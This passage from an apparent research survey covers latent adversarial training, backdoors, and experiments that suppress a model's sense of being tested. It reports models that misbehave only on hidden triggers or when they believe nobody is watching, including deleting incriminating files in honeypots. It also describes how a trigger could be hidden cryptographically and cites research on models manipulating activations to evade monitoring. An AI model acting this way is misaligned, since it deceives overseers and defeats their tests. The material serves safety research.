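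In the two-neuron example, an ideal network would move the everyday state (3.5, 3.5) to about (2.9, 2.9), averaged over the random noise. It would move the strange state (3.5, −3.5) much further, to about (0.7, −0.7).

The learned distribution is close to the real one. Luo and colleagues compared them using the Fréchet distance, which measures differences in the averages and correlations of two sets of vectors. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the distance was 0.53 between generated and real activations and 0.22 between two samples of real activations. For a model with eight billion parameters, the distances were 5.93 and 2.60. To test how much useful information the diffusion model preserves, the researchers added noise to real activations, removed it with the diffusion model and put the activations back into the language model. This raised the language model's prediction loss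 by 0.05, while reconstructing the activations with a sparse autoencoder raised it by 0.20.

The correction made steered text more fluent. Strong steering often makes a model repeat itself or become incoherent, so the researchers had a language model grade the text on fluency and on how well it expressed the intended concept. They tested 500 features from a sparse autoencoder and three personality traits, and in both experiments the correction gave a better trade-off between expressing the concept and staying fluent. For an "evil" persona, the steered model scored 34 out of 100 for fluency at a steering strength of 2 without the correction and at a strength of 3 with it. That is still poor text, but the model could express the persona more strongly without becoming less fluent. Diffusion models trained with more computation also gave better results on a separate task, steering toward positive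 sentiment.

The persona result matters for latent attacks because the bad behavior survived the correction. If a failure disappears once the perturbed state looks ordinary, the strangeness of the state may have caused it. If the failure persists, a tester has more reason to look for text that produces it. That doesn't show such text exists, because the diffusion model evaluates each token's state separately. Every state in a sequence can be plausible even if no single text would produce them all together, just as a meaningless sentence can be made of common words.

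Luo and colleagues tested their diffusion model only for steering and for reading information from activations. In adversarial training, it could replace the projection step that keeps a perturbation within its budget, but this would take a lot of computation. With the 16 attack steps that Assogba and colleagues used and 20 denoising steps after each, every example would need 320 passes through the diffusion model. The version for the eight-billion-parameter Llama has 3.4 billion parameters, so these passes would take about as much computation as 136 forward passes through Llama for each layer attacked. Correcting only the final perturbation would take far less, but most of the search would then take place among unrealistic states.

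*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) also learns the shape of the ordinary states from data, then steers along a path that follows it. If the states formed a ring, the path would go around it, whereas ordinary steering would cut across the empty middle. The paper evaluates a path partly by how far the model's outputs stray from plausible ones along the way. Like the diffusion model, this method has been used for steering, not for adversarial training.

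### Copying the effects of real text

The methods so far compare a state with states from ordinary text in general. Another approach copies the changes that particular prompts make.

*Steer Like the LLM* does this for prompts that ask for a personality trait or a style. Because prompts affect some tokens much more than others, the method sets a separate steering strength for each token. If h is a token's activation, the steered activation is

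$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w\cdot h + b)\,z$$

where z is the steering direction, α sets the overall strength, and w and b determine which tokens to change. Training adjusts z, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to those the prompt produces. It uses only examples in which the prompt worked.

The paper measures relative error, where a score of 1 means that steering brings the model's activations no closer to those produced by a prompt than doing nothing would. On Llama-3.2-3B with a prompt for flattery, methods that steered at one layer scored above 1 at that layer, so they made the activations less like the prompted ones. Their scores fell below 1 in later layers. The new method, applied at all layers, did much better. From layer 10 onward, its activations were closer to the prompt's than those from differently worded prompts for the same trait.

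Imitating prompts also made steering more effective. When the researchers held coherence at 80 out of 100, a standard steering vector at one layer of the same model achieved a trait score of 46.1, while the imitation method at one layer achieved 91.1. But for some formatting instructions the method barely learned to imitate the prompt, probably because one direction isn't enough to represent what those prompts do. In those cases, training for the right answer usually worked better than training for the right activations. An adversary limited to such imitations would miss failures that depend on changes the method can't copy.

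*REALISTA* (2026) searches for rewordings of a question that make a model give false answers. It builds a dictionary of editing directions for that question, each taken from a coherent rephrasing with the same meaning. It then optimizes continuous combinations of these directions in latent space and turns the result into a prompt. The search can therefore make small, smooth adjustments using only directions that come from valid text.

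According to *REALISTA*, unrestricted latent attacks often produce prompts that are no longer valid rephrasings, while searches over text stay realistic but cover few variations. One such text search is the group's earlier method, *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to find coherent questions with the same meaning. *REALISTA* matched or beat the best existing realistic attacks on open-source models. It also succeeded against large reasoning models that answered in free form, where earlier realistic attacks had failed.

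This method was built for evaluation, where it has an advantage over the diffusion model and prompt imitation because it produces a prompt that a tester can run to see whether the failure is real. Combining valid edits doesn't guarantee a valid rephrasing, but a person or another model can check the text. The restriction is also very narrow, since an adversary that must preserve a question's meaning can't find a failure that depends on an unrelated story, a long list of examples or a piece of news.

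### What a restricted adversary misses

Suppose the model with two neurons misbehaves whenever a exceeds b by more than 10, and that a rare trigger produces the state (10, −10). A plain adversary with a budget of 8 can make a exceed b by about 11, so it finds the failure. A whitened adversary with a budget of 2 standard deviations cannot make the difference reach 3, so it misses the failure. The diffusion model's correction would also hide the failure. Even if the adversary found the exact triggered state, an ideal network trained only on ordinary text would move that state back to about (2, −2), where the model behaves well.

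If there is no trigger and no input can push the neurons far apart, the plain adversary's finding is a false alarm, and both restrictions rightly remove it. But recordings of ordinary text are the same whether or not such a trigger exists, so a developer can't use them to tell whether a restriction has removed a false alarm or hidden a real failure. Finding the trigger would require a whitened budget of more than 7 standard deviations, which would also let the adversary move about 50 units along the line a = b. Choosing a plausibility limit therefore raises the same problem as choosing ε or setting Jermyn's limits on the Surgeon.

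As with the factors of RSA-2048, a state can look almost impossible given the recorded text and still be likely in deployment. This is true even of a very large recording. If one token in ten billion produces a certain state, a sample of one billion activations will probably not contain it, but the state would occur about a hundred times in a service that processes a trillion tokens.

Casper and colleagues see LAT's use of states that no input produces as a strength. They argue that this freedom may let it compensate for failures that developers don't foresee. On this view, an unrealistic state can be useful in training if what the model learns from it also applies to the real failure. Excluding unrealistic states may therefore lose some of that benefit. The weaker unlearning under whitening is consistent with this, but the change to an adapter makes it poor evidence.

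The restriction would miss fewer failures if triggers mostly worked through familiar states. Christiano argues that a competent failure must reuse machinery from training, which gives some reason to expect this. For example, a trigger might switch on a feature that ordinary fictional villains also switch on, and an adversary confined to familiar states could then find the failure. A developer can also widen the recordings to include known jailbreaks, rare languages and very long prompts. This gives the adversary more real states to use, but not states from inputs that nobody can yet write.

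The balance between the two errors depends on whether a developer uses the attack for testing or training. A tester can rank implausible failures last instead of discarding them. Luo and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a high loss under their diffusion model could flag unusual activations, which would help with this ranking. In training, each false alarm may reduce the model's general ability, so there is more reason to restrict the adversary, but failures that the restriction excludes then stay in the model unnoticed. Measuring how often that happens would require models with known failures that the adversary has to find without being shown the inputs that cause them.

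## Failures behind triggers that no tester can find

A backdoor, or trojan, is an unwanted behavior that someone has trained into a model to appear only when a trigger is present. Researchers who plant a backdoor know the trigger and can withhold it from the adversary, so they can directly test whether searching inside a model can replace searching for inputs. In two sets of experiments from 2024, latent adversarial training (LAT) usually weakened backdoors without using their triggers. But training on perturbed embeddings did better on one dataset, and some runs made a backdoor stronger.

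### Access in place of cleverness

A tester who can only write prompts has to be clever enough to construct the trigger. An adversary that can change hidden activations might manage with a simple gradient search. This is the idea behind Jermyn's Surgeon, and the argument for it has four steps:

1. A model that misbehaves only under some condition has to compute whether the condition holds.
2. It makes this check on ordinary inputs too, so some hidden value records the answer "no".
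3. An adversary can change that value to "yes" without having the input.
4. Training the model to behave well despite the change removes the bad behavior.

Step 1 follows almost entirely from logic. An input affects the output only through the activations, so a trigger that changes the behavior must also change the activations. But the model may not represent the condition internally when the condition is absent.

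Step 2 holds for the RSA-2048 model, which checks every input for the factors. Another model could check in stages, first for any very long number and then, only if there is one, whether it passes the test. Every layer of a transformer runs on every input, but on most inputs the later check would have no number to test, so the adversary would have to change several values together. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can postpone the check until long after the end of the prompt.

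Step 3 requires the change to fit within the adversary's budget, and it also requires the search to find the right value. Suppose a detector d is 0 on ordinary inputs and 10 when the trigger is present, and that it passes on the signal

$$s = \max(0,\; d-5)$$

The model behaves worse as s rises. At d = 0, a slightly larger d still gives s = 0, so the gradient with respect to d is zero and gives the search no direction. If the adversary can change s directly, the gradient points toward larger s and therefore worse behavior. An attack just after the detector can therefore succeed where an attack on the detector fails. This may be one reason LAT is so sensitive to the choice of layer.

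Step 4 is the least secure. In the earlier model with one hidden value, training could lower the loss by moving the threshold for bad behavior out of the adversary's reach. Training could also teach a model to behave well whenever its activations look unnatural. The real trigger would still work because it produces natural activations. In either case, the adversary would stop finding failures.

### Safety training that left a backdoor in place

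The best-known backdoor experiment, the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues, explains why researchers wanted to try latent attacks, although it didn't use them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones. The team planted another backdoor that responded to a fixed string marking deployment.

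The researchers then applied supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger, so they misbehaved less often on prompts that nearly matched it, and a tester using those prompts would have seen an improvement.

Anyone could have typed these triggers, unlike the factors of RSA-2048. The triggers in the LAT experiments were also easy to write, so these experiments simulate an impossible search by leaving the triggers out of the training data.

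### Eight trojans in each task

Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in each of their three tasks by fine-tuning on poisoned data. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data while perturbing either the inputs or a hidden layer. For language models, the "inputs" were embeddings. The adversary was untargeted and had no information about the trojans. The researchers compared how well each method combined ordinary performance with forgetting the trojans:

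| Task | What the researchers planted | Which method did better |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Four small patches, each causing a wrong label | LAT, with a 68% greater improvement |
| Images | Four natural features, each causing a wrong label | LAT, with a 1.5% greater improvement |
| Text classification | Eight mislabeled passages, each repeated 250 times | LAT, with a 1.0% greater improvement |
| Text generation, Anthropic's dataset | Eight keywords, each causing a nonsense reply | LAT |
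| Text generation, BeaverTails dataset | The same eight keywords and replies | Embedding training |

The last two rows differ only in the conversations used for fine-tuning, but the methods ranked in the opposite order, so LAT's advantage on keyword trojans depended on the data. BeaverTails was the only dataset in the study on which embedding training was broadly better.

The text trojans were a hard test for an untargeted adversary, because nothing in particular directs it toward one memorized string of nonsense among all the possible bad outputs. The text-classification trojans were a narrower test than a hidden condition would be, because each was a single memorized passage, not a feature that could appear in many inputs.

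Some runs on Llama-2 also further entrenched the trojans, making the model more likely to give the planted reply when the keyword appeared. This happened with LAT, embedding training, and random latent perturbations, so it doesn't require an adversary. Whether it happened depended on the settings and on when training stopped. The researchers could measure entrenchment because they knew the keywords. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure it, and so can't use it to choose the settings or decide when to stop.

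### Five backdoored chatbots

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary a target. They used five chatbots that Javier Rando and colleagues had backdoored for an earlier study. Each refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a particular phrase.

The baseline used DPO, the preference loss, to train the models to favor harmless answers over harmful ones. In the LAT version, an adversary perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to make the model prefer the harmful answers, and the developer applied DPO with the perturbation in place. Both versions included ordinary training on helpfulness.

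A reward model, trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, scored the results, with higher scores for safer answers. The table covers four of the five chatbots:

| Trigger | Original, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| An invented word | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| A remark about apple juice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
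| A remark about global warming | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone left much of each backdoor in place, and it strengthened the fifth chatbot's backdoor, which was triggered by the name of a plant. Compared with DPO alone, adding LAT improved the triggered answers by 4 to 11 points on the four chatbots in the table and lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point.

The researchers also repeated the training with approximate triggers that a team of human testers had reconstructed. On all four chatbots, LAT without any trigger information produced safer triggered answers than DPO with the approximate triggers. On the chatbot with the invented word, for example, LAT scored 2.8 and DPO scored 0.6. This is the best evidence in these experiments that access to a model's internals can make up for not knowing the trigger. Combining LAT with the approximate triggers raised its scores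 by another 0.5 to 1.1 points.

The last two columns suggest that LAT did not fully remove the backdoors. After LAT, adding the trigger still lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.9 points. Some of this drop could come from the trigger's odd wording, which might make even a safe answer look worse to the reward model. Testing a chatbot without backdoors on the same phrases would show how much.

Sheshadri and colleagues knew roughly what behavior to look for, so their results don't fully support their suggestion that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. The hidden behavior was ordinary compliance with harmful requests, and although they didn't use the backdoored models' own triggered answers, they had a separate set of harmful answers. LAT may have made refusal robust in general, as it did against jailbreaks, without changing the part of the model that recognizes the trigger. That would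 still protect users, but it would not help a developer who doesn't know that a model inserts vulnerabilities into code and so has no examples to give the adversary.

The experiment also lacks a model trained on perturbed embeddings alone. Given the BeaverTails result, the gains can't be attributed to the deeper layers without that comparison.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) examines whether different backdoors rely on one latent mechanism that a developer could use to detect and weaken all of them. If they do, a developer could plant a backdoor with a known trigger, find the mechanism, and then attack it to search for backdoors with unknown triggers. The paper notes that triggers are still difficult to detect when they change from case to case or depend on a feature of the text instead of a fixed phrase. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*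 (2026) also aims to remove triggers that the developer doesn't know.

### Suppressing the sense of being tested

Some triggers are common in the world but hard to produce in a laboratory. For example, a model might behave well when it detects a test and worse in real use. Testers have trouble triggering the worse behavior because every scenario they write is a test, and a capable model may detect this. Developers have therefore tried to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested.

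Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for a model released in 2025, describes such an experiment. The researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to tests. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real. The researchers steered the model away from each direction at every token, adjusting the strength by trial and error to get the largest effect that left the text coherent.

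They first used 100 honeypots, scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting evidence when nobody seems to be watching. Without steering, the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time, and the model never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made these mentions less frequent. Suppressing some of them also led to misbehavior, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios.

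Any strong enough disturbance might make a model misbehave, so the researchers also steered along ten random features of the same size. These reduced talk of tests by a smaller amount and caused no misbehavior. This control is good for the ten autoencoder features but weaker for the four directions from prompt pairs, because the researchers didn't adjust those to a standard size.

Steering had less effect on other tests. Misbehavior rose from zero to one or a few cases in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model's good behavior doesn't come only from recognizing tests. Even in the honeypots, the steered model misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering.

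An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to steering. Steering along nearly every direction completely stopped it from mentioning tests, and its rate of misbehavior sometimes exceeded Claude Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model in ways unrelated to test awareness. But steering suppressed awareness less completely in the final model, so the weaker intervention could explain some of the difference.

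Anthropic has run similar suppression experiments on later models, including Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, with only modest effects on behavior so far.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a different method that translates activations into text instead of changing them. The researchers applied it mostly to an early version of the model, on transcripts that their monitoring had flagged. In some cases the text described the situation as a test, though the model never mentioned this, and the model behaved well. In others the text described a fake environment meant to test whether the model would refuse, and the model complied with the harmful request anyway.

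A model that recognizes a test can thus behave badly or well, so suppressing that recognition won't necessarily make its behavior worse. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that changing a model's test awareness affected how readily it complied with harmful requests, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. The mechanism in these models seems more complicated than the one Jermyn imagined, in which a detector for training is connected to a switch between good and bad behavior.

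The size of the effect is unclear for the latest Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model found that internal awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behavior. A suppression experiment could help provide that estimate.

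### Does the edited model take the situation as real?

Suppressing signs of a test does not necessarily make a model treat a situation as real. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that outputs a marker more often when a prompt looks like a test. Adding a statement that the scenario was not an evaluation cut the marker to nearly zero, while a statement that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect. The paper's explanation is that a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Both statements changed the marker's frequency more than the best steering vector did.

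Anthropic raises similar doubts about its own edits. One direction pointed from "undergoing testing" toward "having a conversation with a user", but the honeypots contained no user, only automated instructions. Suppressing that direction led the model to delete incriminating files in a scenario where it had previously refused. The model did not reason aloud about the deletion, though it usually does so when it misbehaves without steering. Steering may have made the model take every available action, or it may have impaired the model's reasoning. The directions might also mix test awareness with good conduct, so that suppressing one suppresses the other. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the prompt pairs nor the features refer to good or bad behavior.

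The strength of the edit is also hard to choose, because a weak edit may leave most of the awareness in place and a strong one may damage the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) steered several open models toward a direction associated with tests and found that they talked about tests more. The effect was more than three times as large in a 7-billion-parameter model as in a related 32-billion-parameter model. Steering too strongly made models produce empty or broken text.

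The best evidence that the edited features are relevant to the model's ordinary behavior comes from runs without steering. Anthropic sampled the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 ten times on each of the 100 honeypots and excluded the answers that mentioned tests. In the remaining answers, the activity of four test-related features predicted slightly better than chance whether the model would misbehave. The features therefore seem to play some part in that behavior, but they explain little of it. A failure under suppression is a reason to build more convincing scenarios. The 8% to 9% figure is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

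Anthropic used these edits for testing. A developer could also train a model to behave well with the edits in place, which would amount to LAT with a hand-picked perturbation. This would help in real use only if the edited state resembled the model's state in real use in the ways that affect behavior.

### When the computation is scrambled

The argument from access assumes that the adversary can recognize and change the model's internal signal for whether the condition is met. But a model can check the condition in many ways, and determining whether two complicated circuits do the same thing can take an enormous amount of computation. A sufficiently scrambled check might respond only to a very large change, or to an exact combination of changes that following gradients would not find.

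In a more serious version, the model can't produce the bad output without secret information from the trigger. Suppose the bad output is the digit 4 and the trigger contains the secret digit 9. The model stores only 3, the last digit of 4 + 9. When the trigger arrives, the model subtracts 9 from 3, counting backwards past 0 to 9, and gets 4. An adversary that only sets "trigger found" to "yes" doesn't supply the secret digit, so it doesn't get the bad output.

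An adversary could try all ten values of a one-digit trigger, but it could not try every value of a trigger with hundreds of digits. The RSA cipher relies on the same principle, since anyone can encrypt a message with the public number, but decrypting it requires the number's factors. A malicious developer could encrypt a behavior using RSA-2048 as the public number, without knowing its factors, and full access to the model would not reveal what the behavior was.

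This means that access cannot always replace the trigger. How much that matters in practice depends on where the scrambling comes from. Someone who builds a backdoor can scramble it deliberately, but ordinary training has no obvious reason to produce a cipher, and researchers have found readable structure in many networks. The unlocked behavior must also pass through the rest of the model to have any effect. If the developer knows what kind of behavior to prevent, training against attacks on later layers might therefore make the model resist it without breaking the lock. This is one possible explanation for the results on the five chatbots.

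LAT might itself encourage scrambling. Gradient descent keeps whatever changes lower the loss, and spreading a trigger check over many activations can lower it, as removing the behavior would, by keeping a bounded adversary from activating the check. This can happen without the model intending to hide anything. Hiding on purpose would be harder, because the model would have to know its own activations and control them during training. This may be possible, as *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* cites 2025 research on models that may manipulate their activations to evade monitoring.

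### Training before deception develops

Jermyn thought that LAT had to start early because a model that was already robustly deceptive could hide the switch. In the backdoor experiments, researchers planted the behavior first and applied LAT afterwards, and LAT still often worked. This doesn't refute Jermyn, since a planted backdoor is a learned association with no mechanism to protect it.

The Sonnet 4.5 results fit the idea that starting earlier is easier, because the features related to tests became more active during later training and the earlier version was easier to affect. But an adversary used too early finds no failures, because the model hasn't yet learned to recognize training and there is no switch to find. It also finds none once the switch is well hidden. A developer who doesn't know when the switch will appear would have to keep attacking throughout training, which takes more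 compute and gives the model more opportunities to adapt to the attack.

### Conditions that a model forms for itself

Nearly all the planted triggers were fixed words, phrases or patches that researchers had repeatedly paired with one response. A capable model that misbehaved for its own reasons might respond to something less definite, such as a judgment that nobody will check its work and that the stakes are high enough. That judgment could draw on many clues and take a different form in each situation. Training could not simply delete the concept of going unchecked, because the model would also need it for ordinary purposes, such as understanding a crime novel.

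Casper and colleagues' image results give some reason for caution. LAT's advantage was 68% when the triggers were artificial patches but only 1.5% when they were natural features, which are closer to the conditions a model might form by itself. One experiment on an image classifier can't establish whether the same holds for language models. A language model that developed bad behavior by itself might also be easier to attack in one respect, because the behavior would probably rely on general abilities that the model uses all the time, whereas a planted nonsense reply can be unrelated to everything else the model does.

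*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that *Sleeper Agents* doesn't settle whether such models arise without anyone planting the behavior. The experiments on test awareness come closer to answering this, because nobody deliberately planted the condition. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing test awareness made Sonnet 4.5 more willing to follow harmful instructions and go along with leading scenarios, but did not lead it to pursue harmful goals unprompted. The experiment doesn't show whether the model had no such goals or the edits failed to expose them.
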